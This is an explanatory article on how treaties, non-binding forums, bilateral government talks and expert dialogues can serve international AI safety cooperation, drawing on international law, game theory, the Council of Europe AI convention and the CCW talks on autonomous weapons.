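# Treaties, bilateral talks and expert discussions as routes to international AI safety cooperation

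## What makes a route to cooperation formal or informal?

International cooperation on AI safety is joint work by governments, companies and researchers in different countries to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In some cases, states negotiate a treaty that legally binds them. Much of the rest happens in large forums that end in a statement, in talks between two governments, and in meetings of experts who speak only for themselves. People who work on the subject commonly call treaty-making formal and expert meetings informal. These labels are useful but imprecise, because how strict a process's rules are doesn't determine whether its result is legally binding.

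No government can deal with the dangers of AI entirely within its own borders. In *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues (2026) sort the gravest risks into malicious use, loss of control over AI systems, and systemic risks, such as the failure of a system on which many banks or hospitals rely. A model built in one country can cause any of these in another. Competition adds to the danger, because a developer that expects its rivals to skip safety tests has a reason to shorten its own. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of expert meetings, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) feared that American and Chinese developers might both leave out safety measures because each believed the other would not match them. Stanford researchers concluded this year that the performance gap between American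 and Chinese models had effectively closed, according to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026). A handful of companies, most of them in these two countries, hold much of the knowledge about how the strongest models work, so regulators elsewhere depend on what those companies and their governments choose to share. In July 2026 a UN scientific panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

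### What "formal" can mean

Berman, Duquet and colleagues (2012), in *Introduction and Key Issues Surrounding Informal International Lawmaking*, distinguish three ways in which cooperation can be informal. It is informal in its process if it runs through a loose network or forum instead of an organisation founded by treaty. It is informal in its actors if regulators, cities or central banks take the place of foreign ministries and heads of state, and informal in its output if it produces a guideline, standard or declaration instead of a treaty. Cooperation can have some of these traits without the others. For AI, it helps to make slightly finer distinctions and consider legal force, official mandate, fixed procedure, participants and publicity separately.

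Legal force depends on what states intend. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, usually after each state has approved it domestically. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) applies this idea to an agreement "whatever its particular designation", so an agreement's title does not by itself determine whether it is binding. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong as an example of a declaration that is a treaty, and the 1992 Rio Declaration as an example of one that only sets out aspirations.

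A non-binding agreement is a promise between governments that carries political but not legal weight. Such agreements can be hard to distinguish from treaties in practice, so the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on the distinction. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented five draft conclusions on behalf of the Commission's drafting committee. The committee's definition covers written agreements that "as such" create no rights or obligations, and have no other binding effects, under international law. A clause in which the participants deny any wish to be bound is normally enough to show their intention, but the same text might also contain a procedure for settling legal disputes, which suggests the opposite. Where the text has no such clause, a reader has to weigh several signs together, including the circumstances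 in which the participants adopted it and how they behaved afterwards. The words "as such" allow for indirect effects. For instance, a non-binding agreement can serve as evidence of how states interpret an earlier treaty, and it can have binding effects under a participant's national law.

Ratification is the domestic step, often a vote in parliament, by which a state accepts a treaty it has signed. International lawyers also use the word for the act that follows, when the state formally confirms its consent to the other parties, and South Africa's Department of International Relations & Cooperation warns against confusing the two. Many routine bilateral treaties take effect on signature, without ratification. Where a treaty does require ratification, a state that has only signed it is not yet bound by its terms, but must refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat its purpose. The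 Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, therefore does not yet oblige states that have signed but not ratified it to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, although Ebner and colleagues write that it already obliges its signatories to do so.

### Mandate and procedure

A formal process has an official mandate and a fixed procedure, whether or not its result binds anyone. The mandate is authority from a government or an international organisation to carry out a task. The procedure is a set of rules, agreed in advance, about who chairs, who may speak, how often the body meets and what it produces. An informal process has neither a mandate nor a fixed procedure, and can be anything from a private call between officials to a meeting of scientists.

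The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, has a formal mandate and detailed procedures. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) describes it as the first universal forum on AI governance under a General Assembly mandate. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the Dialogue to two days a year, alternates it between Geneva and New York, and excludes military AI. Two co-chairs, one from a developing and one from a developed country, identify the main topics and draft a summary, and a panel of 40 scientists presents an annual report. However, Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the Dialogue produces no binding outputs and that governments do not negotiate the co-chairs' summary, which lowers its political weight.

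An exchange of notes is far less formal than the Global Dialogue in procedure but far more formal in law. One government sends a signed letter setting out the terms, and the other replies with a signed letter repeating them. Each side keeps the letter the other signed, and the two letters together make a binding agreement. Ministers, diplomats or heads of department can sign. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, governments often choose this method because it is fast, and sometimes because it avoids a vote in the legislature. Two governments could use it to promise to warn each other after a serious AI accident, without a conference, a chair or any public debate beforehand.

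A body can also develop elaborate procedures without a treaty. Westerwinter, Abbott and Biersteker, in *Informal Governance in World Politics*, give the example of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a network of banking regulators. No treaty established the committee, yet it may operate just as formally as some treaty-based organisations. Conversely, the World Trade Organization has a detailed treaty, but its members bargain by informal rules that depart substantially from the treaty's text. A document that sets out how a body should work is therefore weak evidence of what happens in practice.

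### Who is in the room, and who hears about it

Diplomats sort talks into "tracks" according to who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials who speak for their governments. Track 1.5 talks include both private experts and officials, with the officials acting in an unofficial capacity. Track 2 talks include only private experts. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) stresses that neither Track 1.5 nor Track 2 carries the official weight of government talks. Both let participants speak more freely. An official in a Track 1.5 meeting, for example, can suggest an idea and hear how the other side reacts before it enters the policy process at home. Talks can also change track. The talks that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track 2 and ended as Track 1.

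Track 2 participants attend as private citizens, but they may have close contacts in government as long as everyone understands that they speak for themselves. Guest and colleagues expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than their American counterparts, and thought this could limit what they could say. They saw a precedent in the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists on nuclear weapons, where the Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs. Private citizens also take part in official diplomacy. USIP's *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* gives the example of former president Jimmy Carter, who acted as an intermediary on behalf of the US government.

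An expert dialogue is a Track 1.5 or Track 2 meeting, or a series of them, on AI risks. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing run one of the longer series, a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes how it takes up questions before governments have fully worked out their positions. A topic-based discussion is a narrower informal exchange, limited to one technical or policy question. In December 2025, for example, American and Chinese non-government experts met in Vienna for a day to discuss only how their countries might work together on AI and nuclear energy. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026) is the chair's summary of that meeting.

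Whether a route is public cannot be inferred from its other properties. The UN Charter requires member states to register every treaty with the UN Secretariat, which publishes it, and a state cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before any UN body. The quiet exchange of letters should therefore become public eventually, even if nobody outside the two ministries knew of the negotiation. Organisers of expert dialogues have no such duty and can decide how much to disclose. Many apply the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers also consider keeping some or all participants' names secret, which makes it easier for people to attend but can make the event less credible to outsiders. They see value in a readout, a short public account of the meeting, because it lets people in both countries know that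 experts on the other side share their worries. Secrecy attracts some governments to informal arrangements. Westerwinter and colleagues report research in which absolute monarchies chose such arrangements with one another because they let leaders hide the benefits.

### Four routes

Most of what governments and experts have tried or proposed for AI safety cooperation falls into four routes. A multilateral treaty binds three or more states. A large non-binding forum, such as the UN Global Dialogue or the international AI summits, brings together many governments, and usually companies and researchers. Bilateral government talks are Track 1 meetings between two states, and expert dialogues take place on Track 1.5 or Track 2. The entries below describe the usual case, and each route has exceptions.

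| Route | Participants | Mandate | Usual output | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral treaty | Representatives of three or more states; outside experts may advise | Authority from each state to negotiate and sign | A treaty text | Binds the states that consent to it, usually by ratification |
| Large non-binding forum | Many governments, often with companies, researchers and civil society groups | A resolution of an international organisation, or an invitation from a host government | A declaration, a chair's summary or voluntary pledges | None as such; political weight varies |
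| Bilateral government talks (Track 1) | Officials of two governments | Instructions from the two governments | A better grasp of the other side's position; sometimes a joint statement or agreement | Usually none, but binding if both governments intend it |
| Expert dialogue (Track 1.5 or 2) | Private experts; on Track 1.5 also officials in an unofficial capacity | None from a government | A chair's summary, a joint statement or private briefings for officials | None |

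### Four jobs

Whether a route is adequate depends on what the parties need from it, and cooperation on AI safety may serve four different purposes. One is to build a shared view of the risks. Governments that disagree about what could go wrong will struggle to agree on a remedy, and may come to talks expecting to discuss different things. At the first official US–China talks on AI, the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Scientific assessments, common lists of risk types and glossaries of safety terms for speakers of different languages all help build a shared view. Guest and colleagues thought that writing such a glossary could itself be a basis for cooperation.

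Another use of these routes is to exchange information about accidents, test results or weaknesses in safeguards. One example is an incident channel, an agreed line through which one government warns another of a serious AI incident. But useful information can also help a competitor. Even a meeting about safety can spread insights into how to build more powerful systems, so Guest and colleagues advise organisers to set rules against sharing technical specifics and to favour conceptual questions.

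Parties may also need to coordinate on common methods. If two countries test models for dangerous abilities in different ways, neither can make much use of the other's results. Both gain from settling on one method, or at least on methods with comparable results. They may argue for a long time about whose method to adopt, since each would like to keep the one its own companies already use, but once they agree, neither has much reason to abandon the agreement.

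Restraint works differently when it requires the parties to give something up. Suppose two governments agree that no company will train a model above a certain size without a licence. Both are safer if both comply, but either could gain a lead by breaking the promise while the other keeps it. Each will therefore want verification, meaning that others check whether a state or company does what it promised. The measures that Guest and colleagues put forward for experts to discuss included licences for the most advanced training runs, safety evaluations before a model's release, and the tracking of large clusters of AI chips. A state that accepted these would give up some speed and secrecy, and would want to know that its rival had done the same.

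A single topic can involve all four jobs. To set up a system for reporting AI incidents, countries have to agree on which events are dangerous enough to count, send one another the reports, and use a common form. They may also want to require reports of failures that embarrass a government or a leading company, which is a form of costly restraint. An informal process is a substitute for a formal one if it does the formal one's job, and a complement if it helps the formal one do it. When experts draft a reporting form at a private meeting, the meeting is a substitute if companies and agencies simply start using the form, and a complement if governments later write it into a treaty. Ebner and colleagues expect informal diplomacy to work as a complement, a "practical bridge" that builds trust and a common language of risk while binding regulation remains a task for states.

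## Why do states leave some agreements informal?

Governments sometimes choose an informal agreement even when they could conclude a treaty. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, offered an explanation that later writers have built on or disputed. By long-standing convention, a state that signs a treaty stakes its reputation on keeping it, which makes its promise more credible. A government may prefer an informal agreement because it wants to avoid a formal, visible pledge or the political obstacles to ratification, to settle a matter quickly and quietly, or to have terms that it can easily change or abandon. States use informal agreements even when the stakes are very high, as they did to end the Cuban missile crisis.

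Most of these reasons concern the time, staff, money, consent and political exposure that a route requires before it yields anything. The wish for changeable terms is different, because a promise that one state can easily drop is worth less to the other. Much of the later debate is about whether governments accept that loss in exchange for flexibility, and what else might explain their choice. The question remains unsettled. Guzman and Meyer observed in *International Soft Law* that scholars had not agreed on why states use "soft law", a loose name for commitments that fall short of a treaty.

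### Informal bodies as substitutes and complements

Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, extended this reasoning from single agreements to standing bodies. They studied groups of states that meet regularly with a shared idea of what the meetings are for, but have neither a founding treaty nor an independent secretariat. Their examples include the G20 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members follow common guidelines on nuclear exports. States give up less autonomy to such a body than to a treaty-based organisation with its own staff. They can also adapt more freely, control more easily who learns what, and spend less on negotiation. Vabulas and Snidal assume that governments prefer the weaker institution when all else is equal, so a theory must explain why they ever choose a stronger one.

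Vabulas and Snidal argue that informal bodies are weak at enforcement. Members can pool information, produce joint work and settle on common norms, but they have no independent staff to monitor them or pursue those who cheat. An informal body can therefore substitute for a formal organisation where members have little reason to cheat, or where cheating would do the others little harm. Vabulas and Snidal add cases in which governments refuse to let outsiders scrutinise a sensitive area. The need for scrutiny remains in those cases, so an informal body may be all that governments will accept and still be inadequate.

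Governments also use informal bodies instead of formal ones when they want speed, secrecy or room for ambiguity. The Cartagena Group, 27 countries that wanted ambitious results from the UN climate talks, met informally to discuss emission cuts that could have become contentious in a ratification debate at home. But members of informal bodies can easily withdraw. They also forgo ratification, which can win public support for an agreement, and the public debate that would hold them to account.

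An informal body is more useful as a complement to a formal organisation when governments are unsure what the others want or how a problem will develop. They can try out ideas at low risk and look for a solution that each expects the rest to adopt, then carry it out through the formal organisation or separately at home. They can also agree in advance on what the formal organisation should discuss. Such informal talks are particularly helpful in a crisis. In August 2011, according to the South Korean government, the G20 states held a conference call about falling financial markets, with no public announcement, formal agenda or published minutes.

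Members of an informal body may see it as a complement to a formal institution, while outsiders see it as a substitute. G8 members used their summits to build consensus before meetings of the International Monetary Fund. To countries outside the group, it could seem that the great powers had already made the decision. An AI safety arrangement between the United States and China might look much the same to other countries.

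### Trading legal force against other terms

Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, found it puzzling that states would weaken their own promises. Two businesses that negotiate a complex deal normally want an enforceable contract, so that each can rely on the other. International law offers few means of enforcement, so one would expect states to use whatever they have. Yet many agreements include none of the three that Guzman considered: legal force, a procedure for settling disputes, and monitoring of the parties. Each gives states more reason to comply, and they can use more of one to make up for less of another. For example, a treaty with strict reporting and no dispute procedure might influence behaviour as much as one with light reporting and compulsory adjudication.

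He explains this by contrasting agreements between states with business contracts. A business that breaks a contract usually pays damages, so the money it loses goes to the other party. A state that breaks an agreement mostly loses reputation, and the injured state gains little or nothing from that. Stronger terms therefore make a breach less likely but increase the two states' combined loss if one occurs.

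A hypothetical example shows how this can count against a treaty. Suppose a breach would cause two states a combined loss of 4, and the chance of a breach under a non-binding agreement is 30%. The expected loss is 1.2. A treaty adds a reputational loss of 3, which raises the loss from a breach to 7. If the treaty lowers the chance of a breach to 20%, the expected loss rises to 1.4 and the states are better off without it. If it lowers the chance to 10%, the expected loss falls to 0.7 and the treaty is worth having, as long as the losses from negotiating it are less than the 0.5 saved.

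Guzman rejected the argument that states leave agreements informal to gain flexibility. A state may value its own freedom to leave, but it must accept the same freedom for its partner. If both want an easy exit, they can write a treaty that lets either leave with as little notice as they like. He did accept that domestic politics explains part of the choice. A non-binding agreement needs no formal ratification, and it can be a compromise between domestic groups that want a treaty and those that want no commitment. To the extent that non-binding agreements are easier to renegotiate, he attributed this to domestic politics too. This matters for AI because technical terms may need frequent revision, and each revision of a treaty could require new domestic consent.

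Legal force is also a poor guide to how much an agreement requires of states. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2005) distinguished it from substance, meaning how far states must change their policies, and from structure, meaning the arrangements for monitoring and for dealing with non-compliance. The treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2002, for instance, was binding, but it covered nuclear reductions that their presidents had already announced. States can trade legal force against substance, as Raustiala also noted, so negotiators who insist on a treaty may have to accept weaker obligations. *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution* (Verdier, 2015) reports consistent research, which found that states generally comply better with binding agreements but that non-binding ones may be more ambitious. High compliance with a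 treaty can therefore be a result of its weak obligations.

In his later work, Guzman went further and argued that the label "law" matters less than the overall level of commitment. Raustiala (2008), in *Raustiala on How International Law Works*, partly agreed and compared a treaty, on this view, to a promise on special red paper, which everyone takes as a sign that the parties are serious. If they are right, a non-binding agreement that lets each side examine the other's test records could restrain AI developers more than a treaty with no checks.

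Even treaties can be informal in places. Koremenos (2011) gives several reasons why a treaty might lack a dispute procedure. The problem may not call for one, or very precise wording may make a procedure unnecessary. But states sometimes deliberately leave out provisions that would be useful.

### Regulators, legislatures and powerful states

The explanations so far assume that states pick the form that suits the problem. But Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, suggested that the growth of informal organisations may owe as much to politics inside powerful states as to any change in the problems that states face. He counted 31 informal intergovernmental organisations in 1975 and 179 in 2005, when they made up roughly a third of all intergovernmental organisations.

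The form of an agreement depends heavily on who negotiates it. Elected politicians and the ministries they control tend to prefer treaties, which carry prestige at home and are harder for a successor to undo. Independent regulators tend to prefer informal arrangements, which keep legislators, lawyers and diplomats out of their affairs. Politicians may also choose informality when opponents at home could block a treaty. If governments disagree about the form, the one with the most bargaining power is likely to get its way. In the 1940s, opposition in the United States to a planned International Trade Organization led American policymakers to build up the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade instead, which had no full organisation behind it. European governments may have preferred something more formal, but had to accept this.

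Roger tested his account on 90 organisations that 25 OECD countries, mostly rich democracies, created between 1950 and 2005. He looked up who had sat on each country's delegation, scored the delegates by whether they came from an independent agency, and gave larger economies more weight. The probability that an organisation would be informal rose by about 20% with a one-standard-deviation increase in the role of independent agencies, and by about 13% with an equivalent increase in domestic constraints. It fell by about 15% with greater scope for cheating, as Vabulas and Snidal would expect. But uncertainty and urgency, which are prominent in arguments for informality, had no significant effect, and organisations with more need for secrecy were less likely to be informal.

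Roger's findings about negotiators are more persuasive than his failure to find an effect of uncertainty or urgency. Delegation lists show who took part, whereas he had to infer urgency from the type of work an organisation does and uncertainty from its subject area. He also warns that his theory may not apply to non-democratic states, where rulers face fewer domestic constraints and supposedly independent agencies often have less autonomy. The theory may therefore explain an American or European preference for a network of AI testing agencies better than it explains a Chinese preference for one. It is also a reason to check whether such a network would address the danger or mainly serve the agencies' interests.

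### What an informal promise leaves hidden

Making a treaty is slow and laborious, but a government that consults its agencies and wins over its legislature gives other states some evidence that it intends to comply. A government that skips these steps doesn't provide that evidence. Verdier calls this the dilemma of informal governance, because states choose informality to avoid work that helps deter cheating.

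Verdier models it as a repeated game between two states. In each round, chance determines which state the agreement favours. If both comply, the favoured state gains *f* and the other loses *b*. States differ in *b*. If *b* is negative, the state benefits from complying even when the agreement favours its partner, so it will cooperate whatever its partner does. Verdier calls this a "harmony" type. If *b* is positive, the state would rather collect the gains when the agreement favours it and refuse to comply when it doesn't. It then faces a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Each state knows its own *b*, but its partner may not.

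If a harmony type proposes a treaty, negotiation and ratification impose a burden, *m*, before cooperation begins, and a breach leads to one round of retaliation. Verdier shows that for a suitable *m*, states with a high *b* will decline, while harmony types and states with a small positive *b* will join and comply. Acceptance therefore shows that a state's *b* is not high. If the harmony type instead proposes an informal arrangement, *m* is zero and nobody retaliates. Every state accepts, and those with a positive *b* then cheat. The harmony type can't tell which kind of state it is dealing with until that state has had a chance to exploit it.

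Verdier also used the model to examine whether uncertainty about the future favours informality. When an agreement leaves some cases unclear, both states claim them. Under a treaty, each state then punishes the other for what may be an honest disagreement, while states with an informal agreement keep cooperating. In his simulation, informal agreements therefore did better than treaties with no third party to interpret them, but only if both states were harmony types. When most cases were unclear, a treaty that let a third party settle them did better than an informal agreement. Like Guzman, he found flexibility a poor reason to stay informal with a partner who might cheat.

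Verdier's own solution is an outside option, meaning another partner to turn to. A state that can leave a cheating partner for someone else doesn't need to know in advance whom it is dealing with, and the threat that it will leave gives partners with a small positive *b* a reason to cooperate. Verdier compares this to unmarried couples, who have less legal protection than married ones but can leave more easily. He finds that great powers used informal instruments more freely during the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe and after the Cold War than in periods of rigid alliances. This solution does little to help the United States and China on AI, since neither could replace the other with a third country whose developers matter as much.

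The model probably understates the consequences of breaking an informal agreement. Verdier acknowledges that a government may lose standing with its own public or with other states, but considers these losses indirect and unreliable. Vabulas and Snidal give them more weight, because a state that breaks a public promise may find it harder to negotiate a treaty later.

### An illustration with two states

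A simpler game shows when trust is enough and when breaking an agreement has to leave a state worse off. States A and B each decide whether to test their most powerful AI models for dangerous abilities before release or skip testing. The payoffs are invented numbers for how much each state values an outcome, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
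| **A skips** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states do best if both test. A state that tests alone falls behind and still faces the danger from the other's models. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will test. Testing then gives A an expected payoff of 4*p*, and skipping gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Testing is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 2/3.

If A thinks B is as likely to test as not, testing is worth 2 to A and skipping is worth 2.5, so A skips, even though it would prefer that both tested. Suppose meetings between their experts raise A's estimate to 0.8. Testing is now worth 3.2 and skipping 2.8. If B's estimate has risen as well, both will test, and each will want to keep testing as long as it expects the other to. In this case, talks that raise trust can be enough without a treaty or penalties.

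Now suppose that skipping alone brings a large commercial or military lead, which raises the lone skipper's payoff from 3 to 5. Skipping is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Testing is still worth 4*p*, so it would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma. More trust would not lead either state to test, because each does better by skipping even if it is certain its rival will test.

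A penalty for breaking the agreement can make testing the better choice. The advantage of skipping is (2 + 3*p*) − 4*p*, or 2 − *p*, so the penalty must be larger than that. With *p* at 0.8, it must exceed 1.2. More trust lowers the penalty needed, but even at *p* = 1 it must exceed 1. If the other side would notice only half of all breaches, the penalty for each one it notices must be twice as high, or more than 2.4 when *p* is 0.8. The dispute procedures and monitoring that Guzman discussed are therefore important.

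### Is a promise to test worth anything?

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that even in the easier version of this game, B learns nothing from A's promise to test. Suppose A has decided to skip. It still wants B to test, because it gets 3 if B tests and only 2 if B skips. A will therefore promise to test whether or not it means to. The expert meetings in the illustration raised A's estimate of *p*, but on Aumann's argument B's assurances alone shouldn't have done so.

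Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, contrasts this argument with a reply by the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, who suspected that such talk would work anyway. If A expects B to believe its promise to test, A expects B to test too, so A does best by keeping its promise, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3. Both arguments are logically consistent, and which one holds in practice depends on what people believe about each other.

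Charness tested this with 252 people, nearly all students, in Barcelona. They played for small sums over ten rounds, with partners changing at random. In each pair, one player could first send a written note stating their intended move. In a version of the game with the same 2/3 threshold as the illustration, both players chose the cooperative move in 84% of pairs when a note came first, compared with 21% when the players could not communicate. In a prisoner's dilemma, the notes were nearly useless. Although 79% of them promised cooperation, players cooperated only 10% of the time.

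In another version of the easier game, 88% of pairs cooperated when the sender wrote the note before choosing a move, but only 38% did when the sender had to choose first. A government whose developers have already fixed a release schedule may be in a similar position to the sender who chose first, and its assurances might deserve less trust than those of a government that has yet to decide. The form of communication may matter as well as its timing. Charness describes an earlier experiment in which both players sent messages. They announced the cooperative move 81% of the time but made it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. Governments also differ greatly from students playing for pocket money, because they have more to lose and include many people who may disagree about what to do.

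States can also let each other see what they do, which solves a problem of trust but doesn't remove a temptation to cheat. If A tests first and B can observe this, B no longer has to rely on A's word. In the easier game B will then test too, because 4 is better than 3. In the harder game B will skip testing anyway, because it gets 5 instead of 4.

Repetition can make compliance worthwhile. Suppose the two states play the harder game every year, and any breach leads both to skip testing the following year before they resume. A state that cheats gets 5 now and 2 next year, while one that complies gets 4 both times. Complying is better for a state that values next year's payoff more than half as much as this year's. Verdier treats such retaliation as a feature of treaties, since a state that never legally bound itself gives others no legal basis to punish it. But in this game retaliating only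 means not testing, which needs no legal basis. The states must still agree on what counts as a proper test and be able to tell when the other has skipped one. Otherwise, an honest misunderstanding could set off a cycle of retaliation.

A series of meetings can also achieve more than a single exchange of promises. Aumann and Hart (2003) proved in *Long Cheap Talk* that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when one side is strictly better informed than the other, though more talk won't always help. Repetition works only if states expect a next round and value it. A state that expected its next model to give it a permanent lead would have little to fear from a year of retaliation.

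## What does it take to make a treaty on AI?

A treaty can provide the monitoring and penalties that make mutual restraint worthwhile. But governments first have to agree to negotiate, settle a text and win approval at home, and somebody can refuse at each step. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a treaty on AI in 2024 after about five years of work. By contrast, governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014 and have still not agreed to negotiate a treaty on them.

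### From mandate to national law

Most multilateral treaties go through the steps below, although states sometimes combine them.

| Step | What happens | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments authorise talks and set their aim | Any participating state if the forum needs consensus; otherwise a large enough group of opponents |
| Negotiation | Delegations draft the text | Delegations that reject the wording, or governments that send them no instructions |
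| Adoption | Negotiators settle the final text | One state under a consensus rule; more than a third of those voting under a two-thirds rule |
| Signature | A government signals that it intends to join | Each government, for its own country |
| Ratification | A state accepts the treaty, often after a vote in parliament | The legislature, or a government that never asks it to vote |
| Entry into force | The treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified | States whose ratification the text requires |
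| Domestic law | Legislatures and regulators turn the obligations into national rules | A legislature that passes no law or provides no money |

Before a treaty's text is adopted, one state may be able to block it for all the others. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a conference adopts a text by a two-thirds vote unless the states present choose a different rule. Many disarmament bodies require consensus, so any participating state can block a decision. After adoption, a government that dislikes the treaty can usually keep only its own country out.

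A treaty's conditions for entry into force can restore a single country's veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 listed states, and thirty years later it has still not taken effect. If a treaty on advanced AI required ratification by both the United States and China, either could hold it up indefinitely. Without that requirement, the treaty could take effect but leave out a country where companies build many of the strongest models.

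Ratification may not be enough to change what companies do. In the United Kingdom, for example, courts generally can't apply a treaty until Parliament puts its terms into national law. A treaty that required licences for large training runs would also need an agency to issue them, and inspectors with a legal right to enter data centres.

### The US Senate and the ways round it

Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. When all 100 vote, 34 can block it, and neither party has held two-thirds of the seats since the 1960s. In 2012, a UN convention on the rights of disabled people failed even though senators voted 61 to 38 for it. Many treaties never get a vote. The United States signed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1970, for example, but has not ratified it.

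Presidents therefore make most international commitments through executive agreements, which bind the United States under international law but do not need the two-thirds vote. Congress approves some of these agreements by an ordinary majority in both houses, as it did in 1972 for an interim agreement with the Soviet Union that limited missile launchers. The president makes others using powers the office already has. The 1963 agreement that set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow took effect on signature.

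A president could probably use an executive agreement to set up an AI incident channel, since this mostly commits officials to talk to each other after an accident. An agreement that requires forcing private companies to stop a training run is harder. Unless an existing statute gives the government that power, Congress would have to pass one, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

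Executive agreements are also easy for a later president to abandon. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Senate approval offers only limited protection against withdrawal. In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved thirty years earlier, without another Senate vote.

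### The Council of Europe's convention

The AI convention began as a feasibility study. The Council of Europe says a temporary committee started work in 2019, and a second committee took over in 2022 to draft and negotiate the text. All 46 member states took part, along with the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States, Japan and Canada. Sixty-eight representatives from civil society, universities and industry also took part. The organisation adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

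Ten parties signed that day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. In October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database page, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories, made up of 20 states and the EU. The Council of Europe's list from early June had 20 because Albania signed on 15 June. Only the EU has ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May 2026.

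The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. It has one so far, from the EU, which is not a member state. Once the requirement is met, the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more signatories ratified this month, including three member states, it could not take effect before April 2027, about eight years after work began.

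Parties must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and take steps to reduce them. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must have a way to complain, and people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Authorities must also be able to ban or suspend particular uses. The parties meet regularly under the convention to monitor how it is carried out, and can make findings and recommendations. States outside the Council of Europe that join the convention must help pay for this monitoring.

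The convention exempts much of what matters for catastrophic risk. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. It also does not cover national defence, or research and development unless tests of a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very dangerous model and keep it in the laboratory without the convention applying, at least until tests put someone's rights at risk.

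Governments can also choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to private companies directly or take "other measures" that serve its purpose. Treaty Database records that Norway chose the direct route and Ukraine the alternative. The EU declared that it would meet its obligations regarding companies through the AI Act, which it had already passed. The EU was the first party to ratify, and it may have had relatively little to change, which fits Raustiala's point that negotiators can give up demanding obligations in exchange for legal force.

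China took no part in drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention, so it can join only by invitation after the convention has taken effect. The Council has shown that dozens of governments can agree on a binding AI text within a few years. But they reached that agreement without China, and they did not ask the United States, the other leading AI power, to restrain its military or its laboratories.

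### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Talks on autonomous weapons have included the major military powers and moved much more slowly. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Informal expert meetings began in 2014, and a review conference in 2016 set up a formal group of government experts.

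According to a document from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2025), the parties asked this group in 2023 to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". They added that the work should not prejudge the kind of instrument. Supporters and opponents of a treaty could therefore work on the same text while disagreeing about its purpose.

That disagreement divided the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating binding rules or were open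 to it.

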